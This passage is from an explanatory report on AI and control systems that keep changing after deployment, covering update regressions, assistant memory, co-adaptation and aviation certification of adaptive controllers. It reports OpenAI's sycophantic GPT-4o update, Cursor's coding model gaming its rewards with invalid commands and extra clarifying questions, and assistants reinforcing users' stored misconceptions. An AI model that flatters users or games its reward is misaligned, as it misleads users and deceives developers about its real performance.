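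These figures use a strict standard, since a grade of 2 counts as an error if the human gave a 3. But random variation does not explain the changes, because overall agreement barely moved when the researchers repeated the Gemini tests three times.

One possible safeguard is to keep the old version and use it when the new one seems likely to regress. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one update, choosing those requests by the new model's low confidence repaired 40% of the regressions on school maths. In another, the same method identified none of the regressions on programming tasks, while comparing the two models' outputs identified 29.4%. The safeguard also discards some correct new answers, and only one of the three cases they tested showed a clear net gain in accuracy. The new version still has to be tested on the work that people actually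 do.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, even though users had apparently liked the update in testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version, whose release was completed on 25 April, was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of good answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

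By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Feedback from use was part of the cause. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user may like a flattering answer and later regret acting on it, but the rating records only the first reaction. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish tests that separate the effect of each change.

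OpenAI had only weak warning signs before it released the model. The results of the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so users had no reason to reconsider how far they trusted the assistant.

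OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but a test for sycophancy will not catch other unexpected changes in behaviour. OpenAI could withdraw the update because it still had the previous version and could restore it for everyone.

Strictly speaking, GPT-4o did not learn while in use. OpenAI collected feedback, trained a new version and released it as a frozen model. But companies can repeat this cycle so quickly that the difference almost disappears for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trained its programming model on users' reactions and released a new version as often as every five hours. That rate would allow 33 versions in a week. If each version lost the ability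 to do 1% of the original tasks that still worked, and no later version regained it, about 72% of those tasks would still work at the end of the week. Real updates also regain some lost abilities, but users could still find it hard to learn the weaknesses of any one version.

The programming model also learned to avoid penalties in ways its developers had not intended. At first, training discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later, it asked more clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Engineers corrected both problems by changing the rewards.

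Before each release, the company tested for significant regressions. In a trial with users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These figures are averages, so they can't show how many tasks that used to work had stopped working. Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users expose such tricks faster than simulations do, which is plausible if users notice them.

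### Assistants that remember their users

An assistant's answers can change even if its model stays frozen. Many assistants store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. The answer is then

*y* = *f*(*x*, *θ*, *M*),

where *x* is the question, *θ* is the model's fixed parameters and *M* is the stored memory. *M* works much like a learned state, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers, and one person can get a different answer next month.

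An assistant's memory is often useful. Someone who has mentioned a nut allergy should not have to repeat it before asking for a recipe. But memory can also affect answers that should be the same for everyone. *PersistBench* (2026) describes one form of this problem, called memory-induced sycophancy, in which an assistant reinforces a user's stored beliefs when the question calls for a neutral, factual answer. For example, someone who once said that antibiotics cure colds might later ask how to treat a cold and get an answer that treats the mistaken belief as true.

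*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested this with artificial conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. Across three memory systems and five language models, the assistants were more sycophantic when they used stored memories than when they received the earlier conversations themselves. The step that turns conversations into memories accounted for a substantial part of the increase. This may be because a short note can keep the user's belief but drop the discussion that cast doubt on it.

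OpenAI, by contrast, reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but said it had no evidence of a broad increase. The two findings are compatible because the experiment used conversations that contained misconceptions, while most of what people tell an assistant is probably harmless.

A good memory system therefore has to select when to use stored information. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as the situation requires. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes learning this judgment from people's choices between answers that use memories differently. This could capture differences in taste that a fixed rule would miss. But people may prefer the answer that agrees with them, as the GPT-4o update showed, so the training would need a separate check on accuracy.

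### When the person and the system both adapt

When a system learns from its user, both keep changing. The user learns what the system does well and asks for more of it, and the system uses those requests and the user's reactions as data. Errors that the user tolerates or overlooks can then become training examples.

Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 replies to customers and 50 contain a mistake. The user corrects 40 and sends the other 10 unchanged. If the system counts every unchanged reply as a success, those 10 mistakes enter its training data as good work. They make up only about 1% of the 960 unchanged replies, but they are all mistakes that this user tends to miss. Training may therefore remove the errors the user notices and leave the rest. As the user sees fewer mistakes, they also have less reason to check.

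This is a realistic worry, because a system that treated silence as approval would have recorded a success each time Bailey and colleagues' students missed a failure. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the code has a similar weakness, because a wrong edit can stay if nobody notices the error.

Even deliberate corrections do not always improve a system, and people find it hard to tell when they have made it worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a computer agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each round, the software switched to whichever of several ready-made agents best matched the corrections. In the group that received every update automatically, only 65% of the updates improved performance across a range of grids.

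The other participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse. When an update was harmful, people who saw both agents on the grid they had just corrected chose the better agent only 42.0% of the time, less often than chance. People who saw a grid chosen to show the largest difference in score chose the better agent 72.7% of the time.

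This suggests that developers should show users what an update changed, including what it made worse. In the experiment, the software could find the most revealing grid because every agent had a known score, but developers may not have such a score for a writing assistant or a household robot. Solomon and colleagues also found that participants thought the demonstration on the familiar grid better explained the effect of their feedback, although it was worse at revealing harmful updates. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation works.

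### Whether the pair settles down

Mutual adaptation would be less of a problem if the person and the system soon settled into a stable pattern. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested whether this happens in three experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. Its height depended on their own action, *h*, and on a hidden action by the machine, *m*. The machine had a different goal, so the best result for the participant was not the best for the machine.

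In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action, *m*, to minimise its own cost, ½*m*² − *hm* + *h*², where *h* is the person's action. This cost is lowest when *m* = *h*, so the machine kept moving its action towards the person's. When it moved very slowly, people treated its action as fixed and chose their own best response. The pair settled close to a Nash equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing its action alone. When the machine moved quickly, it matched the person's action almost at once. People could then steer both actions and got a better result for themselves.

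In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person responded to it and adjusted its strategy accordingly. The person adapted in turn, and the pair moved towards another predicted equilibrium, which again benefited the person.

In the third experiment, the machine set its action as a multiple of the person's. It tried slightly different multiples and kept moving towards whichever lowered its own cost. Unlike in the earlier experiments, the pair ended up close to the machine's ideal result, which was worse for the person. People still chose the best option available, but the machine had changed their options by adjusting the multiple.

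In all three experiments, the pair moved towards a result that theory could predict, so designers might be able to work out in advance where a learning rule will lead. The experiments also show that a stable relationship can be bad for the user, who may have no sign that anything is wrong. But the task was extremely simple, with one number for each side and a goal that never changed. Over months of use, people's goals change and developers change the assistant.

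When a robot shares control with a person, there may be a tradeoff between performance and trust, because a robot that always does what its user expects can't lead them to a better method. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes an experiment comparing a robot that always pursued the best goal, one that followed the user's preference, and one that adapted to the user while giving them a chance to adapt to it. The researchers hypothesized that the robot with the fixed goal would perform best, the one that followed the user would earn the most trust, and the mutually adaptive one would fall between them on both measures.

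*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of the field, lists work on rehabilitation robots, navigation systems and devices controlled by muscle signals. Several of the studies propose a mathematical framework or a way to measure adaptation. Long trials with working professionals would better show whether a person and a system that have adapted to each other stay that way after an update or a change of task.

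### Whether personalisation makes a system more predictable

Personalisation can also make a system easier for its own user to predict. An assistant that has learned that its user always wants short answers in British spelling will surprise them less often. Someone whose device adapts to the way they naturally move may have less to learn about it.

*First Contact* (2022) applied this idea to an interface that turns a user's commands into actions. It scored interfaces by mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Here, a high score means that the user's commands have consistent effects. In every task tested, users performed best with the highest-scoring interface. This supports the idea that adaptation can improve predictability and performance together, although the user study had only 12 participants, who moved a cursor on a screen.

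Developers can also make updates more compatible for particular users. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended Bansal and colleagues' penalty by fitting it to each user. Choosing a suitable version of the penalty for each user improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 12.7% on average. The gains ranged from 3.9% to 60.5% among six of the simulated users, and some versions of the penalty made the trade-off more than 20% worse for certain users. Personalised updates are worth testing, but developers can't assume they will help everyone.

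Predictability alone is also not enough, because an assistant that agrees with everything is very easy to predict but almost useless for finding mistakes. Personalisation is safest for matters of taste, such as layout or answer length, where the user is the best judge of success. It is riskier for facts and safety limits, where the user may be wrong and the system should sometimes disagree.

What one user has learned about a personalised system may not apply to a colleague's copy, and testing one copy gives an assessor only limited evidence about the others.

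## Why learning in service defeats conventional verification, and how aviation responds

Aviation authorities approve software on the assumption that its makers can specify what it should do, predict what it will do, and verify its behavior before anyone relies on it. A program that keeps adjusting its own parameters after approval breaks this assumption, because the authority examines one set of values and the aircraft later flies with another. Engineers have used adaptive control since at least the 1960s, including in guided bombs, but in 2016 Wilkinson and colleagues reported that no commercial aircraft had used such a controller.

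The main guide to aviation software is DO-178, maintained by the standards association RTCA. Officially, it describes one acceptable way to satisfy the regulations. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that companies generally treat it as compulsory because nobody has defined another way.

Under DO-178, developers write requirements precise enough to test, break them down into more detailed ones, and then write the code. Before running each test, testers decide what result it should give. They also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests run. If some lines never run, either a test is missing or the lines may have no purpose.

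Suppose a program sounds an alarm whenever an engine reading is above 50. It treats all readings above 50 alike, and all other readings alike, so testers need only a few examples. If the readings are whole numbers, tests at 49, 50 and 51 cover both groups and the boundary. The program should stay silent at 49 and 50 and sound the alarm at 51. Once it passes, the results apply to every copy until someone changes the code.

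### Why tests are not enough

Now suppose that the alarm learns. It compares each reading with its threshold, then moves the threshold one tenth of the way towards the reading:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.1 × (reading − old threshold).

Wilkinson and colleagues raise several objections to verifying a learning system by testing, and they apply even to a program this small.

The parameters can take too many values to test individually. If every reading is either 40 or 60, the threshold has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values after ten readings and more than a billion after 30. All of them lie between 40 and 60, so even a restricted range can contain too many values to test. Real parameters vary continuously, so they have infinitely many possible values, and a system may have thousands of parameters.

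Testers also can't write down the expected result, because the alarm's threshold depends on every earlier reading. A reading of 51 should sound the alarm if the threshold is 48 but not if it is 53. With a neural network, testers could copy the current weights and calculate what the network will do. But that calculation comes from the system under test, so it can't show what the network *should* do. Testing can also change the result of the next test, because the alarm learns from test readings too.

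Finally, structural coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly the alarm has been tested. A single reading runs all the alarm's code, so testing one threshold out of a billion gives 100% coverage. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that engineers needed techniques for sorting learned states into groups that behave alike and for measuring how many of those groups the tests had covered, neither of which existed in 2016.

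A learning system can perform well for a long time and still be in an unsafe learned state. Jacklin points out that different sets of weights can fit the same data, for example when two sensors on a wing measure the same movement. Suppose a program multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results. When both sensors read 10, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 10, and so do weights of 3 and −2. The two pairs give the same result whenever the sensors agree, so earlier flights with both sensors working would not reveal the difference. If the second sensor then fails and reads 0, the first pair gives 5 and the second gives 30.

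Learning can also go wrong when the aircraft is flying well. The errors are then small and mostly sensor noise, so the system may fit its parameters to the noise and become unstable. Engineers can switch off learning when errors are small, or add small disturbances to give the system something useful to learn from, although the disturbances make control slightly worse. Jacklin considers such fixes hard to verify mathematically but fairly easy to evaluate in simulation.

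Simulation also has limits. Engineers often run every combination of a few chosen values for each parameter. Three parameters with five values each need 5³ = 125 runs. (Jacklin gives 243, apparently by calculating 3⁵.) Ten parameters at five values each need nearly 10 million runs, which would take 113 days at one second per run. Even then, the runs would not test the values between the chosen ones.

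### Two alarms with different histories

Two identical learning alarms, each with a threshold of 50, go into service on different aircraft. The first receives ten readings of 60 and the second ten readings of 40. Each reading closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the threshold and the reading, so after ten readings about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the original ten-point gap is left.

| | First alarm | Second alarm |
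|---|---|---|
| Starting threshold | 50 | 50 |
| Ten readings | 60 each time | 40 each time |
| New threshold | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| Response to a reading of 50 | Silent | Sounds |

Both alarms have worked exactly as designed. But the first sounded at every reading of 60 and became less sensitive each time. If those readings came from a developing fault, it has started to classify the fault as normal.

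The order of the readings matters as well. An alarm that receives ten readings of 60 and then ten of 40 ends with a threshold of 45.8. If the order is reversed, it ends at 54.2. A summary of an aircraft's readings, such as their average, is therefore not enough to predict how its alarm will behave.

This alarm gives old readings less and less weight as new ones arrive. If both aircraft received identical readings from then on, their thresholds would be less than one point apart after 25 readings. A system that gives old data as much weight as new data would take much longer to converge, and aircraft on different routes may never receive the same data.

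This divergence weakens the evidence from fleet experience. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with the same fixed program, the manufacturer gains 3 million hours of experience with it. With learning alarms, the manufacturer gains 3,000 hours with each of 1,000 increasingly different systems. Those hours still test the learning rule, which all the copies share, but a good record on one aircraft is weaker evidence for the threshold on another.

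Use in service alone can't prove the highest levels of safety, even when every copy of the software is identical. Jacklin notes that certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion. If that means per flight hour, showing it with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year. Authorities therefore depend heavily on evidence gathered before the software enters service, and learning in service undermines that evidence.

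Incident investigators would need to know the threshold at the moment of the incident. By testing a new alarm from the factory, they would learn how it behaves at 50, but the one on the aircraft may have been at 56.5. Because the learning rule is deterministic, they could reconstruct the threshold from a full record of the readings, or they could read it directly if the aircraft had stored it. Without either record, they might never be able to reproduce what happened. Mechanics could also cause confusion by moving an alarm to another aircraft, since it would keep the threshold it had learned on the first one.

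Common training also becomes harder. Pilots regularly switch between aircraft of the same type, and their manual could describe the learning rule but not give the current threshold. A pilot used to the first alarm might dismiss the second as oversensitive, and one used to the second might assume all is well when the first stays silent. Displaying the threshold would help, but few systems have a learned state that fits into one number.

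Learning also complicates backup systems. DO-178 recommends that safety-critical software include some redundancy, preferably two systems that calculate the same answer by different methods. Jacklin warns that two adaptive controllers might achieve the same goal in different ways. Comparing them could then show a disagreement when both are working properly, or engineers might have to tolerate differences large enough to hide a real fault.

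### What analysis can still show

These objections apply mainly to testing. Engineers can sometimes prove a property for every possible learned state without testing each one. The alarm's threshold, for instance, is always a weighted average of its starting value and its readings. If all of these lie between 40 and 60, so does the threshold. A reading of 65 will therefore always sound the alarm, and a reading of 35 never will. The proof doesn't establish whether a reading of 50 will sound the alarm, so the manufacturer would have to show that either response is safe.

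Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that engineers first define the properties that keep the whole aircraft safe, such as the permitted range of each parameter, and then rely more on mathematical proof and simulation than on tests. The 2011 edition of the guide, DO-178C, has supplements on such methods. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore thought that learning systems could fit within the existing regulations without major changes.

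The evidence for their optimism is limited. They worked through only one type of flight controller, ran out of resources before finishing their comparison with DO-178C, and could not tell whether some of its objectives posed special difficulties. They also found that some necessary tools did not exist, and called for a demonstration on an actual adaptive system. The FAA sponsored the work but did not adopt it as policy.

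### Which of the 2008 gaps remain

Jacklin, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, reviewed 25 topics in DO-178B, the edition then in force, and judged six harder to satisfy for adaptive software. The other 19, such as providing source code and keeping records of problems, were no harder than usual.

| Harder for adaptive software in 2008 | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Performance requirements | Wilkinson and colleagues proposed limits on stability, learning time and parameter ranges, but did not try them on a real system |
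| Detailed software requirements | The same proposals would help, if engineers can express them mathematically |
| Verification plan | DO-178C supports more use of proofs and models, but coverage of learned states was still an open problem in 2016 |
| Test cases | Models can help to predict results, but there are still too many learned states to test |
| Certification plan | The FAA still had no established method for systems that learn in service in 2024 |
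| Development records | Newer guidance covers data and training records, mainly for frozen models |

There has been real progress on methods, but no gap has fully closed for systems that learn in service. The lack of a certification plan matters most, because a plan would specify how much evidence a company needs.

Some developers disputed that there was a gap, arguing that ordinary methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin accepted that a company could write all the required documents, but pointed out that DO-178B has no measure of whether the plans in them are adequate. The FAA and its representatives decide that case by case, and they had never approved an adaptive flight control system. The first company to seek approval would therefore have to judge what evidence was enough without a precedent.

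Developers might avoid this problem by giving the software a more modest role. Jacklin describes an autopilot with a button that can level the wings from a bank of 75 degrees. The manufacturer certified it as a tool that the pilot switches on, instead of as an automatic adaptive controller. A learning system might similarly qualify for a less demanding category if the pilot had to activate it, but it would be less useful in an emergency that left the pilot no time to do so.

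### The fuel gauge that stopped learning

The fuel-gauge network built by Goodrich and Barron Associates avoids most of these problems because its engineers fixed the weights before flight. They could also test the network against a detailed computer model of the fuel system, which could calculate the sensor signals for any fuel level. They used the same model to train the network. The network needed far less computing power and memory than the conventional table.

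During training, the developers checked the network against separate data to make sure that it had not simply memorised the examples. They then had to rule out strange readings between the points they had tested, since a neural network's output can curve sharply there. Wilkinson and colleagues report that an analytical method showed that the curves stayed within acceptable bounds.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a bound can work. Suppose engineers prove that the gauge's reading changes by at most 2 litres for each unit of sensor signal, and have tested it at points one unit apart. Every signal is within half a unit of a tested point, so the reading can't differ from the nearest tested reading by more than 1 litre. The proof holds as long as the weights stay the same. If the network kept learning, the engineers would have to repeat the proof after every change, or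 find one that covered every change the network could make.

Wilkinson and colleagues add that engineers should show that the learning mechanism is disabled, so that the network can't start adapting again by accident. The training data must also describe the intended behaviour completely and correctly. If the fuel model were wrong about one corner of the tank, every aircraft would have the same error. That is a serious drawback of identical copies, but engineers who find the error on one aircraft know that the others have it too and can correct them all in the same way.

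A frozen network still doesn't fit the usual procedures perfectly. Engineers can trace an ordinary line of code to the requirement it serves, but they can't do this for one weight among thousands. Structural coverage also fails, for a different reason than before. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers, then transfer it to much smaller ones on the aircraft, where small differences in calculation can change its output.

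These problems are more manageable than those of learning in service, because the network does not change while engineers examine it. But they are serious enough that aviation needs new guidance even for frozen models. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still describes DO-178 as insufficient for developing AI-based systems.

### Learned and learning AI in the United States

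The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. This distinction is one of the roadmap's guiding principles.

A manufacturer may collect data from aircraft in service and use it to train a better version of a learned system, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. In the two-alarm example, both thresholds would stay at 50 while the manufacturer studied the readings. It might find that the two engine types normally run at different levels, and propose a threshold of 55 for one and 45 for the other. Engineers could test both settings, and pilots could read them in the manual.

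This lets a fleet improve with experience, but more slowly. The FAA acknowledges that the work of assuring each update limits how often a manufacturer can release one, and it wants methods that keep this work in proportion to the change. Cursor updates its programming model every five hours, which would be very hard to do with a full safety review each time. Some regulators in other industries, however, approve certain changes in advance.

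Engineers cannot review every version of a system that changes continuously. The FAA concludes that they would have to assure the learning process itself, and that new regulations might be necessary, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification. One of its concerns is that a system could learn from unusual or inaccurate data and gradually become less safe, as the first alarm might.

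The FAA gives research on systems that keep learning in service a lower priority than research on learned systems, which are frozen before use. In 2024 it estimated that methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, while work on learning systems would probably remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. This order makes sense because aircraft manufacturers first wanted AI for complex calculations and image processing, which frozen models can do.

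But freezing the model gives up some of the benefits of adaptation. Researchers have developed adaptive controllers to keep an aircraft flyable after damage to its wings or control surfaces. There are too many kinds of damage for engineers to prepare settings for each, so a fixed controller may cope badly with some. However, a controller that can quickly change how a damaged aircraft flies could also make an undamaged one unflyable if it malfunctioned. Jacklin thinks a military programme might tolerate some failures in restricted airspace, but that they would be unacceptable in civil aviation.

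The FAA prefers to start with low-risk projects for learned systems and develop general rules from them. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins Aerospace, describe an early example from that company, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation.

Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing regulations. This is a useful precedent, but the case was an easy one because the network only gives advice, and bad advice about altitude would usually waste fuel before it endangered anyone.

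### The draft industry standard

Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from Level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The more severe the potential failure, the more evidence the manufacturer has to provide.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. A joint committee of the two standards organisations, with members from industry, universities and aviation authorities, began work in 2019. The first edition would cover only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. The model must not adapt in operation, and the standard would apply to aircraft systems only up to level C.

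Manufacturers would therefore be unable to use the standard for a flight controller whose failure could cause a crash, even if they froze the model. Extra paperwork would not help, because they must assess the hazards first, and the standard does not apply if the result is above level C. The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is qualified if it is correct and not qualified if it is incorrect. That approach works for the fuel gauge, but a system that learns in service could become incorrect after it has been qualified.

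The committee plans to cover more techniques in a second edition, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. People can easily confuse this with learning in service, but a developer can train a controller this way in a simulator, freeze it, and install the same version on every aircraft. Its parameters won't change after approval, though it may be hard to verify for other reasons.

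### EASA's levels and real-time task sharing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued general guidance before approving its first applications. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers for "learning assurance", meaning evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model works well enough on new data. EASA also wants systems to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigations. These records would be even more important for a learning alarm, as long as they included its threshold.

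EASA classifies applications by how decisions and actions are divided between the person and the system:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1A | The system gives the person better information |
| 1B | The system helps the person choose what to do, and the person does it |
| 2A | The system can decide and act within a set division of tasks, and the person can override it |
| 2B | The person and the system can change the division of tasks as they work, and the person can override the system |
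| 3A | The system decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision |

Level 2B is adaptive automation as researchers who study human operators use the term. It allows the person and the system to reallocate tasks in real time, but this doesn't require a model that learns in service. CODA, for example, reallocates tasks by preset rules. Testing its 729 combinations of ratings in all three modes would take 2,187 cases. A computer could check all of these, although the dwell times would add more.

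A system with little authority can also change with use. A program that only recommends altitudes would be at Level 1, because the pilot makes every decision. If it adjusted its recommendations after each flight, two copies could still come to behave differently, like the two alarms. EASA's levels describe how much authority a system has, so developers and certifiers have to ask separately whether its parameters can change after approval.

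The approval problems also differ. Verifying every possible handover is not enough for a Level 2B system with fixed rules, because a busy person may still miss a handover, as pilots missed mode changes.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance concentrates on models trained before use and kept under strict version control. If a manufacturer changes the computer that runs the model, it must work out which evidence to produce again. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would initially accept supervised models in aircraft systems only at level C or below, and unsupervised models, whose training examples have no known answers, only at level D.

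The draft industry standard sets the same limit as EASA for supervised models in aircraft. For air traffic systems, its limits are one step higher than EASA's 2024 limits on the scales used for those systems. A manufacturer could therefore follow the draft standard for some air traffic software and still exceed what EASA had said it would accept.

### What changed in 2026

EASA began turning its guidance into formal rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning.

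The proposal is a general framework. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but not the second.

EASA published a new draft of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the final concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules and symbols, and Level 3 systems, which have more authority. None of these additions depends on learning after approval, so a manufacturer shouldn't take them as permission for it.

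The industry standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish it in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee also plans to publish a study of reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027. Its list of planned documents has no separate item on systems that learn in service.

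## Which engineering limits keep adaptation within verified bounds

Engineers can't test every state a learning controller might reach, but they can sometimes prove that its learning rule is safe whatever the controller learns. They can also put limits around the controller in case the proof's assumptions fail. The learning alarm was an easy case because its threshold could never leave the range of its readings. A flight controller is harder because it learns from the aircraft's movement, and what it learns changes that movement.

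### A proof for one variable

The simplest version of model reference adaptive control, which makes an aircraft respond like a chosen model, has one variable. Let *x* be how fast the aircraft is rolling and *u* the controller's command, and let a dash mark a rate of change. The aircraft follows the equation

*x*′ = *ax* + *u*,

where *a* is a constant that nobody knows exactly. If *a* is positive, any roll grows unless the controller opposes it. The engineers want the aircraft to behave like the model

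*x*ₘ′ = −*a*ₘ*x*ₘ + *r*,

where *r* is the pilot's command and *a*ₘ is a positive number that sets how quickly the model settles. The controller's command is

*u* = −*kx* + *r*,

where *k* is the gain that the controller learns. Together these give *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x* + *r*, which matches the model if *k* equals *a* + *a*ₘ. Call this ideal gain *K*. The controller can't calculate *K* without knowing *a*, so it measures the error, *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ, and changes the gain by the rule

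*k*′ = *gxe*,

where *g* is a positive number that sets the speed of learning. If the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than the model, for example, the gain rises and the controller pushes back harder.

To prove that this works, engineers look for a quantity that measures everything still wrong with the system and can never increase. This is called a Lyapunov function, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Here it is

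*V* = ½*e*² + (*k* − *K*)² / 2*g*.

Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives *e*′ = −*a*ₘ*e* − (*k* − *K*)*x*. The rate of change of *V* is therefore

*V*′ = *ee*′ + (*k* − *K*)*k*′ / *g*

= −*a*ₘ*e*² − (*k* − *K*)*xe* + (*k* − *K*)*xe*

= −*a*ₘ*e*².

The learning rule cancels the two terms that contain the unknown *K*. The remainder is never positive, so *V* never rises, and neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit. If the pilot's command also stays within limits, the error must shrink to zero. This is true for any constant *a* and every value *k* takes.

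The proof leaves out some things a pilot would care about, such as how large the error will actually get. Suppose *a* = 1, *a*ₘ = 2 and *g* = 1, so the ideal gain is 3. The gain starts at 0, the aircraft is rolling at *x* = 1, the model is at rest and the pilot commands nothing. The error, which here equals the roll, grows to 1.41 and then dies away. *V* starts at 5, which guarantees only that the error will stay below √10, or about three times its starting value.

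Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, notes that no method can guarantee that a learning controller will reach the best values within a given time. Engineers also need a detailed model of the aircraft to calculate how large the learning errors could become.

In this example the gain stops at 2.41, short of 3. Once the aircraft stops rolling, *x* and *e* are both zero, so the learning rule stops changing the gain. Any gain above 1 will keep the aircraft steady while the pilot does nothing. If the pilot held a steady roll command, a wrong gain would cause a visible error, and the gain would move to 3. Controllers with more parameters need more varied commands to find the ideal values.

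### How small disturbances defeat the proof

The proof assumes that the equation describes the aircraft completely and that its sensors are perfect. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed what can happen when both assumptions are false. Every physical system has unmodelled dynamics, which are the parts of its behaviour that its equation omits, such as the slight bending of a structure or the lag of a motor.

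Their main simulation used a learning rule designed for a simple system like the one above, but the simulated system also had a part that responded about 15 times as fast. The feedback gain started at 0.65, and a fixed gain would be safe up to about 17 by a standard stability calculation. The researchers gave a constant command and added a regular disturbance a quarter the size of the command. The output seemed to settle, but the gain kept drifting until the system became unstable.

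The gain drifts because the learning rule multiplies two signals that both contain the disturbance. Suppose the aircraft in the earlier example is at rest and its sensor wrongly reads *n*. Both *x* and *e* then appear to be *n*, so the gain changes by *gn*². This is positive whether *n* is positive or negative, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. In the simple equation a high gain does no harm, but in a real aircraft it can eventually set off growing oscillations in the parts the equation omits.

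A smaller disturbance delays instability but does not prevent it. The time to instability varies with the inverse square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance quadruples the time. A flight test could end well before anything looked wrong. Filtering the signals did not prevent instability either. A command that oscillated about 2.6 times a second also made the system unstable, although one that oscillated half as fast did not.

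In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that such algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they accepted the algorithms where engineers could guarantee stable control in some other way, perhaps by switching to a known stable backup. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggested monitoring whether the incoming signals contain enough information to learn from, so that the system can stop learning or add test signals when they don't. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data".

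Engineers can also limit the gain. Suppose they know that *a* is between 0 and 1.5. With *a*ₘ = 2, the ideal gain must be between 2 and 3.5, so they keep *k* in that range. Every permitted gain is at least 0.5 above every possible *a*, so the controller will always damp the roll, even if noise has corrupted everything it has learned. The original proof still works because the limits only block changes that would take the gain further from *K*.

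In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a smooth version of such limits to prove that an adaptive controller can tolerate unmodelled dynamics. Their proof covers linear systems in which sensors can measure every state.

Limits also restrict useful adaptation. If damage raised *a* to 4, the ideal gain would be 6, and a controller limited to 3.5 could not stabilise the aircraft. Wider limits would let the controller cope with more kinds of damage but might allow gains that are dangerous on a healthy aircraft.

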